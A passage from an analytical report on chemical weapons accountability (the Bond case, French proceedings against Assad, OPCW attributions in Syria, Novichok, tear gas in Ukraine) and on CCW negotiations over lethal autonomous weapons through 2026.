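| Commander | peace | crime in A, which does nothing | no | no | yes, for keeping the shells |
| Commander | war | same | no | yes | yes |
| Visiting official | peace | crime in A; C need not act | no | no | yes, C must extradite or prosecute |
| Visiting official | war | same | no | yes, and C must arrest on the court's warrant | yes, C must extradite or prosecute |

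In peacetime, the existing rules deal well with the supplier but badly with the chemist, the commander and the official, because the state that has to punish those three is the one that gave them their orders. C may pass a wider law and arrest the official, but nothing obliges it to. If the official were A's president, C could not try him until he left office, even under the draft. The International Criminal Court could try him while he was still in office, because its statute removes a president's immunity.

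### A chemical burn in Pennsylvania

The United States met its duty under the CWC with a 1998 law that copied the convention's definition almost word for word. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, later learned that a friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. In 2006 and 2007 she put two toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob at least 24 times. The friend noticed most of the attempts and suffered one minor burn on her thumb, which she rinsed with water.

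Federal prosecutors charged Bond with possessing and using a chemical weapon. They had a good case under the law's wording, since the chemicals were toxic and Bond did not intend to use them peacefully. She received six years in prison. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the chemical weapons convictions. Six justices held that Congress would have had to state clearly that it meant to take such local crimes away from the states. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that, under the prosecutors' reading, a parent who thought of killing the children's goldfish with vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The other three justices thought the law plainly covered Bond, but would have held that Congress had no power to pass it in that form.

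The general purpose criterion works in a treaty partly because governments do not accuse each other over minor poisonings. In a criminal code, the same wording covers those cases, so someone has to exclude them. The Harvard Sussex proposal relied on prosecutors to do this, but the prosecutors in Bond's case charged her anyway. The reasonable-belief defence would not have helped her much, since she can hardly have thought the poisoning lawful. A better safeguard might be to require a link to a weapons programme, terrorism or serious harm. That could let off a terrorist whom the police catch early with a small amount, unless the law also covered intended use.

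### The French case over Syria

On 5 and 21 August 2013, sarin attacks hit rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. The second killed more than 1,400 people, according to American intelligence. UN inspectors confirmed the use of sarin on 21 August but had no mandate to say who was responsible, and the Syrian government blamed the rebels. Syria had not yet joined the CWC and was not a party to the Rome Statute. In May 2014, Russia and China vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have referred the situation in Syria to the International Criminal Court.

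In March 2021 a French-Syrian woman complained to the French authorities that the attacks had targeted her and her family. Her nationality gave France jurisdiction, as Arab News' *French prosecutors charge former Assad general with war crimes* explains. In November 2023 investigating judges issued warrants for President Bashar al-Assad, his brother Maher and two generals, for complicity in war crimes and crimes against humanity.

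A Paris appeal court upheld the arrest warrant for Assad in June 2024, reasoning that immunity does not cover gassing one's own population because this is not among a president's normal functions. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, disagreed. Its *Ruling of 25 July 2025* (2025) states that a serving head of state has immunity from foreign courts for all acts, official or private, and that customary international law contains no exception for war crimes. It adds that the CWC has no provision on immunity. The immunity is meant to protect states from interference by one another's judges, and the court held that France could not avoid the rule by refusing to recognise Assad as president.

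Opinio Juris' *The French Court of Cassation Endorses Head of State Absolute Personal Immunity* (2025) criticises the court for not mentioning evidence from the Second World War that bears on this immunity. The ruling still allowed a new warrant against Assad, because personal immunity ends with the office and he was no longer president after fleeing to Russia in December 2024. On the same day, the court also decided that former officials cannot claim immunity for their official acts when the charge is genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. That decision concerned Adib Mayaleh, a former governor of Syria's central bank, whom a lower court had already refused immunity, according to FIDH's *Q&A on the 4 July 2025 hearing before the Plenary Assembly* (2025). French judges signed a new warrant for Assad on 29 July 2025, four days after the ruling.

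Bassam al-Hassan, one of the two generals, had been Assad's link to the research centre that developed Syria's chemical weapons. Lebanese officers arrested him in Beirut on 18 November 2026, and Lebanon extradited him on 2 December. France charged him the next day and is holding him, as The Times of Israel's *France charges Syrian ex-general over chemical weapons attacks* (2026) reports. He has not commented publicly on the charges, and no court has judged the evidence.

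CNN found Al-Hassan in a Beirut apartment in 2025, more than a year after France issued its first warrant for him. The BBC and NPR later reported that Lebanon had let him stay under an arrangement involving American authorities, who wanted information about a missing journalist. Lebanon belongs to the CWC, but the convention did not oblige it to try him or hand him over. The Harvard Sussex draft would have required Lebanon to investigate as soon as it learned that he might be there.

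Assad is still in Russia, which is also a CWC party and is equally free to do nothing. In August 2026 a court in Damascus sentenced him to death in his absence for murder, torture and crimes against humanity (Altawell, 2026, *Syrian court sentences Assad, his brother to death in absentia*). The reported convictions do not include a chemical weapons offence. Clémence Bectarte, who represents nine Syrian plaintiffs in the French case, says the French warrants are meant to ensure that he faces justice even if he has to be tried in his absence.

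## Responses to chemical attacks, 2012–2026

The chemical attacks in Syria, and those that Western governments attribute to Russia, are the best-documented breaches of a weapons ban that has inspectors. Governments and inspectors spent years establishing that someone had used a chemical weapon, naming the user, deciding that a state had broken the rules, and penalising it. French judges issued their first warrant for Assad later, ten years after the sarin attacks near Damascus.

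### A disarmament deal in the middle of a war

Syria admitted in July 2012 that it had chemical weapons. In August President Obama warned that their use would make him reconsider keeping American forces out of the Syrian civil war. In March 2013 the Syrian government accused rebels of a gas attack near Aleppo and asked the UN to investigate. The UN inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August. Three days later there was a much larger attack on the suburbs known as Ghouta, and because the inspectors were already in Damascus, they could collect samples there within days.

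The United States prepared to bomb Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, averted the strikes by arranging for Syria to join the CWC, which it did on 14 September. Two weeks later the Security Council made disarmament binding on Syria and threatened penalties for cheating. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad’s chemical legacy*, and by June 2014 ships had carried them out of the country for destruction.

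The 2013 agreement to disarm Syria removed far more chemical weapons than any later response to a chemical attack. It worked because the United States threatened force and Russia wanted to prevent a strike, but it covered only what Syria chose to declare. OPCW staff checked the declaration and eventually listed 26 unresolved issues, some of which could involve large quantities of undeclared agent.

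### Whether, and then who

In April 2014, while the ships were still loading, there were reports of helicopters dropping barrels of chlorine on Syrian villages. The OPCW set up a fact-finding mission to investigate. Bellingcat's *What the OPCW-FFM Report on the Saraqib Chlorine Attack Tells Us* (2018) explains that the mission establishes how likely it is that someone used a chemical weapon, but not who did. Two other bodies investigated who was responsible.

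| Body | Created by | Years | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-finding mission | OPCW director-general | since 2014 | Did someone use a chemical weapon? |
| Joint Investigative Mechanism (UN and OPCW) | Security Council | 2015–2017 | Who used it? |
| Investigation and Identification Team | Conference of all CWC parties | since 2019 | Who used it, where the joint mechanism had not reached an answer? |

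The joint mechanism blamed the Syrian government for three chlorine attacks and Islamic State for two attacks with mustard gas. In its last report, in October 2017, it also blamed the government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun that April. Russia vetoed an extension of the mechanism's mandate two days before the report and vetoed two more attempts to extend it in November, so the mechanism closed.

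Governments that wanted an investigator then turned to the CWC's Conference, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the parties voted 82 to 24 to have OPCW staff identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. By January 2026, according to Defence24, the team set up to do this had issued five reports covering seven attacks.

### How the team built the Douma case

On the evening of 7 April 2018, during a government offensive, two gas cylinders hit apartment buildings in Douma, in eastern Ghouta. Chlorine from one of them killed 43 people. The OPCW team's report, published almost five years later (OPCW, 2023), combines four kinds of evidence.

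Inspectors from the fact-finding mission had entered the two buildings two weeks after the attack and taken samples. Chlorine gas reacts with wood and other materials to form identifiable compounds. The most heavily chlorinated compounds were close to the cylinders, while street samples contained only lightly chlorinated ones. Household bleach splashed around the rooms would not have produced that pattern. Wood from both buildings also contained a pair of compounds that nobody had yet described as products of chlorine acting on conifer wood, so a forger could not have known to plant them.

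The cylinders sat in wheeled metal cradles, with their lifting lugs facing the right way for a crew to roll the cylinders out of a cargo bay. Specialists used the damage to run almost 80,000 simulations of how the cylinders could have fallen. One must have dropped at least 175 metres and the other at least 140.

The team assessed 66 witness statements, 14 of which placed the attack between 19:10 and 19:38. Flight observation data showed five Mi-8/17 transport helicopters leaving Dumayr airbase, 8 to 15 minutes' flight from Douma, between 19:00 and 19:40. The data also showed five helicopters of this type circling over Douma at the time of the attack. Only the Syrian and Russian air forces controlled that airspace, and the team found no sign that the Russians had flown those helicopters. A toxicologist found that the victims' symptoms matched a sudden high dose of chlorine.

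The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that at least one Syrian air force helicopter, under the control of a unit called the Tiger Forces, had dropped the cylinders. This standard, which fact-finding commissions commonly use, requires a sufficient and reliable body of information, which is less than a criminal court needs to convict. At least two sources said that the unit's commander, General Suheil al-Hassan, had asked for chlorine munitions that evening. The team thought this credible but could not corroborate it, so even under this lower standard it reached no conclusion about the chain of command.

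### Russia's objections

Russia maintains that rebels and rescue workers staged the Douma attack by placing the cylinders by hand. The OPCW (2019) published Russia's detailed objections to the fact-finding mission's 2019 report, together with its own replies. One objection was that Syrian helicopters did not fly below 2,000 metres over towns, and that a cylinder falling from that height would have done far more damage. The mission replied that it had worked backwards from the damage and had made no assumptions about an aircraft. The later team, which did have to address altitude, found that the helicopters could have flown below 1,000 metres, after sunset and amid heavy air traffic. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied the flight records that might have proved otherwise.

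Russia also pointed to traces of TNT, which its experts took as a sign that a shell had made the holes in the roofs. The mission answered that TNT turned up in samples from all over both sites because the area had been under heavy fire for weeks. It had found no fragmentation marks from a shell at the building where people died.

In 2019, Russia asked how gas released on a roof could kill people mainly on the first and second floors, and the mission had no good answer. The team gave one in 2023, using two independent models of how the gas spread. Some of the dead had been sheltering in the basement and climbed towards the gas, because the usual advice in a chemical attack is to go to higher ground.

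A more awkward objection came from Ian Henderson, an OPCW employee. His engineering assessment suggested that someone had placed the cylinders manually, but the mission's report did not mention it, as Al-Bab's *Russia issues new challenge to OPCW over Douma report* (2019) notes. Russia told the UN that the OPCW had suppressed evidence and kept most of the inspectors who visited Douma out of the drafting. The team later brought in missile and ballistics experts who were new to the case, and they reached the opposite conclusion to Henderson's. Their work makes his view hard to defend, but the mission would have been more convincing if it had published and answered his assessment in 2019.

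At the OPCW, Russia demanded an end to investigations without site visits (Shulgin, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A. V. Shulgin*). This complaint is fair for some attacks in rebel-held areas, where inspectors had to rely on samples other people had collected, but not for Douma, where the mission took 68 of the 70 samples itself. Syria then refused to let the team in and reported in 2021 that the two cylinders had been destroyed.

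Russia argues that the OPCW team that identifies those responsible for chemical attacks is illegitimate because the CWC gives the OPCW no power to name culprits. The treaty does not mention such a team, but it makes the Conference responsible for reviewing compliance, and its annex already requires inspectors who investigate an attack to report anything that might identify the weapon's origin. The team also cannot find a state in breach of the convention or a person guilty of a crime.

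### Syria loses its vote and gets it back

After the team's first report, on attacks in 2017, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the sites involved and any remaining weapons, and to resolve the open issues in its declaration. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15 to take away Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the OPCW's governing bodies. No member had received such a penalty before, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Syria stayed bound by the convention, and Assad's government went on withholding information.

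The Security Council had threatened heavier penalties in 2013, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. Western governments imposed their own sanctions, and some used force. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian airbase after the Khan Shaykhun attack. The harshest penalty came after the Douma attack. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week before inspectors entered the damaged buildings in Douma. The OPCW's team has not attributed any later attack to the Syrian government. The bombing may have helped to deter further attacks, but the government had also captured Douma by then and had less need of gas.

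Inspectors got proper access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Information given to the OPCW suggested that more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme, besides the 26 Syria had declared. By January 2026 its teams had visited 23 sites, at least two of which Syria may have been required to declare (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*). In May they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria's ambassador put the number at more than 70 and said the finds also included ingredients for sarin. In August inspectors watched the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. In early November they identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use the weapons.

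Under the 2021 decision, the parties were to restore Syria's rights only when the director-general reported that Syria had completed every required measure. The Executive Council restored them on 9 July 2026, by consensus and with 67 states sponsoring the decision, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*. A month later, 19 of the 26 issues were still open. The Council had good reason to reward a government that was opening its predecessor's files, but Syria had not met the original conditions, so the Council was acting on trust in the new rulers.

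### Novichok and a frog toxin

In March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. British scientists identified the poison as a Novichok nerve agent. Britain requested technical assistance from the OPCW, whose inspectors took their own samples to check the finding independently. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the agent's identity and noted its high purity but did not say who had made it. The Skripals survived, but in July Dawn Sturgess died after handling a discarded perfume bottle that contained the same agent.

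British police and intelligence agencies attributed the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury to Russia. Prosecutors charged three men they identified as Russian military intelligence officers, and in December 2025 a public inquiry concluded that President Putin must have authorised the attack. Russia denies any involvement and does not extradite its citizens. More than 20 governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats in 2018, and the European Union created a sanctions list for people and organisations involved with chemical weapons.

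Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia in August 2020 and went to Berlin for treatment. At Germany's request, the OPCW took blood and urine samples. Its laboratories found a nerve agent that resembled the Novichoks listed in the CWC's schedules. The agent was not listed, but the convention's general purpose criterion still covers it. The EU sanctioned six Russians and a research institute. In 2021, 45 states put formal questions to Russia under the convention, and Russia responded largely by asking them questions.

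In 2026 five European governments announced that Navalny, who died in prison in February 2024, had died of epibatidine poisoning. They relied on their own national laboratories, according to the Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026). They too sent Russia formal questions, and it replied on 13 March. In an earlier note Russia had dismissed the charge as "absurd insinuations" and argued that the toxin falls outside the CWC (Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*). The legal argument is weak because Schedule 1 of the convention lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin. The evidence is more open to challenge than in 2018 or 2020 because no OPCW inspector took the samples. By November 2026 the Executive Council had agreed to strengthen the OPCW's ability to analyse such toxins, according to the UK government's *Statement to the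 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

### Gas in the trenches of Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russian troops of dropping tear-gas grenades from drones to drive soldiers out of trenches and into the open, where drones and artillery can kill them. In May 2024 the United States also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. The OPCW said that month that the information from Russia and Ukraine was "insufficiently substantiated". Ukraine then asked the OPCW for technical assistance.

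The first results came in November 2024. A grenade shell and a soil sample from a trench near the village of Illinka contained CS, a common tear gas that armies may not use as a weapon. Ukraine had collected the samples, so OPCW staff checked the chain of custody, the record of who had held each one. The report did "not seek to identify the source or origin" of the chemical, as The Moscow Times (2024) quotes it. Chemistry World's headline, *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*, named Russia as the likely user, though the report had not.

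Two more OPCW reports in 2025 found CS at other places on the front, again without naming a user. None of the three reported chloropicrin. That does not disprove the American charge, because the samples came from only a few incidents. Ukraine also has trouble identifying gases itself. In one month in autumn 2024, its army recorded 323 gas attacks but could identify the chemical in only 15, according to a Ukrainian colonel cited in The Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*.

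On 17 November 2026, Ukraine published its own finding that Russia had used tear gas against Ukrainian troops. Its investigators found a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that they say shows a drone dropping a tear-gas grenade on the troops in September 2024 (Quell (2026), *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). They traced the type of grenade from a Russian state factory through a military arsenal to units at the front, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. OPCW staff confirmed that the procedures met the organisation's standards, which is not the same as endorsing the conclusion. Ukraine is a party to the war, but the pro-Russian video and results from outside laboratories make this case stronger than its unsupported claim of 14,000 attacks.

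Russia calls the accusations groundless. Its ambassador says that Ukraine uses chloropicrin and tear gas, and that Moscow asked the OPCW for technical assistance in July 2025 (TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*).

The United States and Britain sanctioned Russia's chemical defence troops in 2024. By late 2025 the EU had frozen the assets of the 25 people and six companies on its chemical weapons list, which also covers other cases. Within the OPCW, Russia has lost four consecutive elections for a seat on the Executive Council, most recently on 24 November 2026, when it won 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia (Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails for fourth consecutive time to secure seat*). Russia can still vote in the Conference, a right Syria had lost.

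### Which steps needed political support

Laboratory analysis was the most reliable part of the response, because a state with samples could request it without a vote and neither Syria nor Russia could stop it. Naming the attacker took a political decision each time. The 2018 decision gave the OPCW's team a mandate only for Syria. On 25 November 2026, 34 states and the EU called for the organisation to identify those responsible in Ukraine too (Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). The EU says the OPCW already has the authority, while Ukraine is asking the parties to establish a mechanism.

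Penalties depended mainly on politics. Russia's veto protected Syria and also protects Russia, so most sanctions have come from governments that were already Russia's opponents. The Conference could suspend Russia's rights as it suspended Syria's, but it has not voted on doing so, and suspension did little to change Assad's behavior.

The investigations were still useful, even without an immediate penalty. When Syria finally opened its sites, inspectors could work through the issues they had recorded since 2014. The team that investigated Douma must also pass its evidence to a UN body that prepares files for criminal courts, including national ones, where Russia has no veto.

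## Negotiations on autonomous weapons, 2013–2026

In 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Experts met in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The convention's Fifth Review Conference then created a Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group works by consensus, and it did not agree on what an autonomous weapon is until September 2026.

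### A function that software can switch on

An autonomous weapon has no distinctive shape or material. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the term describes what a weapon does. A drone is not autonomous if a remote pilot makes the targeting decisions, and an autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on how it is used. Suppose a missile can recognise tanks. If an operator picks out one tank and fires at it, the American military classes the missile as semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack a tank it finds there, the missile counts as autonomous. With other weapons, a software update may be enough to change the classification.

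By 2015, at least 30 countries already had defensive systems with automatic modes, which protect bases and vehicles against attacks too fast for a person to respond to. CNAS (2021) traces autonomous functions in American weapons back eight decades. One of its examples is a missile designed to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of vehicles chosen by an operator. Each submunition would then search for a vehicle and attack it.

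The Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts submunitions from its ban only if each one detects and engages a single target. A ban on every weapon that finds its own target would therefore cover some weapons that states chose to keep.

### "And" or "or"

For a meeting in 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross defined autonomous weapons as those that can "independently select and attack targets". *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), adds identifying the target. It describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

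Because of the word "and", a system must do all three things to count. If the text had "or", one would be enough, and the category would include ordinary guided missiles and software that only suggests targets to an officer.

| System | "Select and attack" | "Identify, select, and engage" | The same verbs with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile fired at a tank that a soldier has chosen | no | no | yes |
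| Software that spots possible targets for an officer to choose from and attack | no | no | yes |
| Drone that chooses among six vehicles a soldier has identified as enemy tanks | yes | no | yes |
| Drone that searches an area for tanks and attacks them | yes | yes | yes |

The drone that chooses among six vehicles falls outside the group's definition only because of the word "identify". Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that several observers feared the word would narrow the definition. A government could argue, for example, that an officer who loads the profile of a tank into a drone has already identified the target. To prevent this, the draft adds that a system still meets the definition when a human sets the parameters of its targets, but some observers doubted that this was enough.

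The definition changed again before the group adopted it. On the last evening, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how delegates had understood it. According to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript, he said that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of", and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function. Basing the definition on capability avoids the weakness of the CCW's protocols on incendiary weapons and lasers, which depend on what the makers intended.

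In den Bosch also distinguished a category of targets from a "specific group of targets". If operators give a system a category, such as tanks, and it decides which ones to hit, it remains within the definition. A specific group is one that the personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The phrase resembles one in the American directive on autonomous weapons, which classes a weapon as semi-autonomous rather than autonomous if it engages "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). On In den Bosch's reading, the missile with six submunitions would probably fall outside the definition. It is less clear whether a drone would too if an officer who has seen a few vehicles enter a valley sends it to attack "the formation" there.

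### What the December draft would have added

Several of the draft's bans restate existing law that applies to all weapons. The draft prohibits the use of LAWS that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or cannot otherwise be used in compliance with IHL. It also prohibits using LAWS to attack civilians.

Another clause prohibits using LAWS if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) treats this as an application of the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. The clause is still useful because it gives commanders a concrete question to answer. Suppose a drone attacks large vehicles with hot engines. In a desert where only the enemy is driving, a commander can predict fairly well what it will hit. In a town with buses and fire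 engines, the commander cannot, so using the same drone there would be unlawful.

The draft's clearest new rule was that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, except for the minimum needed for training and countermeasures. The chair had taken this exception from the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Acheson reports the objection that the chair had copied only part of it, since the convention also requires states to report on the weapons they keep.

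The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". A ship's crew defending against incoming missiles has seconds to react and little reason to expect civilians nearby, whereas an officer sending a drone over a city has more time and far more to consider, so the right kind of control differs. The draft lists measures that states should take:

- limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks;
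- make sure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission parameters, for instance by learning during the mission;
- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable itself;
- keep it within a set perimeter and use it only against military objects.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States objected that the phrase was new, that IHL does not require such control, and that states understand it differently. The objection is correct about the wording, but IHL already requires some of this control. Attackers must weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and a commander who has no idea what a weapon will strike cannot do that. The listed measures go beyond existing law, but they are only recommendations.

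Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, but the United States and Türkiye never joined that protocol. The draft also recommends that every state conduct these reviews and extend them to later modifications. Reviewing modifications matters more for software than for older weapons, because an artillery shell that passed its review in 1990 still works the same way, while a software update can change which objects a drone attacks.

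Under the draft, people and states remain responsible because they cannot transfer responsibility to machines, and states must have ways to investigate incidents. But the draft does not create a crime. A prosecutor at the International Criminal Court must normally prove intent and knowledge, so an officer whose drone unexpectedly hits an ambulance has probably not committed a war crime. The draft's provisions on training, clear instructions and understandable controls would at least make it harder for the officer to claim ignorance of what the system could do.

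### What the September text left out

The chair revised the draft several times in 2026, and the group adopted the result by consensus as a non-binding final report.

| Provision in the drafts | Existing law or new | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on LAWS that cannot comply with IHL | existing | kept |
| No making, stockpiling or transfer of such systems | new | removed |
| Human judgement and control | new phrase, partly existing duties | kept, as "control and human judgment" |
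| Use only against military objects | new | removed |
| Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable systems (added in 2026) | new | removed |
| Regard for ethical considerations | new | removed |
| Reviews of modified systems | partly new | left for later talks |

In den Bosch presented a revised text on 3 September and explained why it no longer included the possession rule, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought that "should" might weaken obligations that states already had, so he deleted the paragraph and left the matter to possible future negotiations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Armenia regretted that the text did not mention the risk that such weapons might be transferred or diverted.

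The dispute over "predictable" and "explainable" was partly technical. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation said that these words have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether people understand a system well enough to judge its use. This is reasonable, since engineers may find a target-recognition program reliable in tests without being able to explain each decision. But deleting the words removed the standard from the report, and delegates could have defined it better instead.

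Human Rights Watch says that some states, including Russia and the United States, insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. It says the final version dropped references to design and development, and narrowed its scope from all international law to IHL alone. *A Hazard to Human Rights*, also by Human Rights Watch, says the narrower scope matters for policing because human rights law also applies in peacetime, when police might use such weapons. The United States wanted flexibility, including in how people exercise judgement, according to *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

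Much of this happened in the last hours. On the final evening, Türkiye was still explaining how it understood a subparagraph on mission parameters. The following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, France listed, among the report's omissions, limits on a system's ability to change those parameters. Negotiators had apparently removed or cut back the provision overnight. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

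Russia and the United States both welcomed the report. The American delegation singled out the definition and the paragraphs on control and human judgement. Türkiye accepted the text on the understanding that it created no new obligations and did not require constant direct human control of a weapon.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control or accountability, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story. Campaigners wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol within a year, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

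Neither got what they asked for. Early on 21 November the conference agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument over two years and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. Some delegations had refused to accept the verb "negotiate", the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. In 2022 the parties had already told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", according to a United Nations document. The new mandate goes further by requiring an instrument, though a non-binding declaration might satisfy that requirement.

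Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement", but Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC said the conference had missed an opportunity, according to Anews. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the campaign group Lex International, complained that states had merely put the problem off until 2028, WFTV reports.

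Reports of how many states want a treaty vary widely, partly because they count different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, reported that more than 100 states favoured a new treaty. The ICRC used the largest number, the 163 states that backed an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. It described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument.

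A vote for a resolution commits a government to very little, so the lower figures better indicate which governments would negotiate. Support has still grown. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) listed only 40 countries in favour of new law, and one of them, China, wanted to restrict only the weapons' use.

### The case for each position

The ICRC wants to ban LAWS that target people. Its proposed wording covers systems "designed or used in such a manner" that the presence, proximity or contact of a person triggers them. This closely follows the Mine Ban Treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The words "or used" also cover a commander who uses an anti-vehicle system against infantry, which a test based only on design would miss. A drone that recognises and attacks tanks would stay lawful, even though the tanks have people inside.

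The strongest reason for this ban is that a soldier can stop being a lawful target within seconds by surrendering or being badly wounded. A machine would have to recognise this in smoke, in the dark and among people who move unpredictably. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also expects the weapons to spread to police forces, armed groups and criminals. Stop Killer Robots would add a ban on systems that people cannot meaningfully control.

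Opponents can reply that soldiers also misjudge surrenders, especially when tired or afraid, and that a well-tested machine might do better. Russia says LAWS can significantly reduce harm. That may prove true for recognising vehicles, but it is much harder to show for judging whether a person has surrendered. The more serious obstacle is that foot soldiers are a main target in most wars, so armies would be giving up a weapon they expect to need.

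For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC and many governments want binding limits. One proposal would restrict attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus carrying troops is a lawful target, but it stops being one when it returns to its normal route. An officer who has loaded the bus's description into a drone may not learn of the change in time to prevent an attack. Restricting drones to targets that are military by nature would largely remove that risk. Austria also argues that without common rules, each government will interpret IHL in its own way.

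Russia and the United States prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. Their best argument is that IHL already applies to every weapon and outlaws the attacks people fear, whether a person or a machine selects the target. Rules drafted for the technology of 2026 may not suit the technology of 2036, and could keep armies from using more accurate weapons. India has also resisted a binding treaty, and argues that states should not stigmatise an emerging technology. The American objection to the term "human control" is also strong, because a treaty that used the term would only postpone the dispute if its parties understood it differently.

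That argument is strong against vague standards but much weaker against a specific ban on targeting people. General principles have also failed to settle such questions before. In 1899 Britain accepted the principle against unnecessary suffering but maintained that the dum-dum bullet complied with it. The American delegation itself said in September 2026 that the group needed more time to work out how existing rules apply to LAWS. Guidance gives other states no legal complaint against a careless army, though it may be enough for careful ones.

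### Checking who chose the target

None of the drafts creates an inspectorate or requires states to declare their LAWS, and checking a ban on them would be harder than checking a ban on missiles. The INF Treaty's inspectors could measure a canister at a factory gate. Two drones may have identical cameras, processors and explosives but different software, so that one needs a human to approve each attack and the other does not.

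In principle, inspectors could examine a drone's program and test it against simulated targets. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the approved version and later compare it with the software on randomly selected drones in service. But the owner could install a different version after the inspectors left. Armies would also fear that inspectors would learn how to fool or jam the weapon. Türkiye stated in September that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. The definition also makes inspection harder because it depends on what a system is capable of, and a drone gains that capability when someone loads the software.

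Logs could show what happened in a particular attack. A useful log would record the target parameters and who set them, the last human command, and what the sensors detected before the weapon fired. This would help a military prosecutor reconstruct who knew what. It would be weaker evidence for other states, because the army under suspicion would hold the log and could alter or withhold it. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its own records unless it has already transmitted them. Enemy radio jamming could prevent that transmission, and is one reason to give drones autonomy.

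Outsiders would have little other evidence. The remains of a landmine can show that its victim set it off, but a crater does not show whether a person approved the strike. If a drone hits a moving vehicle while the drone's radio link is jammed, that suggests autonomy, but the operator may have locked on to the vehicle earlier. A captured drone is better evidence because the other side's engineers can examine its processor and any software left on it.

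Legal reviews are useful mainly inside a government. A lawyer who sees the test results can stop a purchase or insist on limits before troops receive the weapon. But each state reviews its own weapons, and under the December draft it would share only its general practices, voluntarily and subject to secrecy. If it published summaries of its reviews, including the conditions attached to each weapon, other governments could compare those conditions with how it used the weapon in the field. The summaries would not show that the weapon's software was still the version the lawyers had reviewed.

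### Leaving the consensus forum

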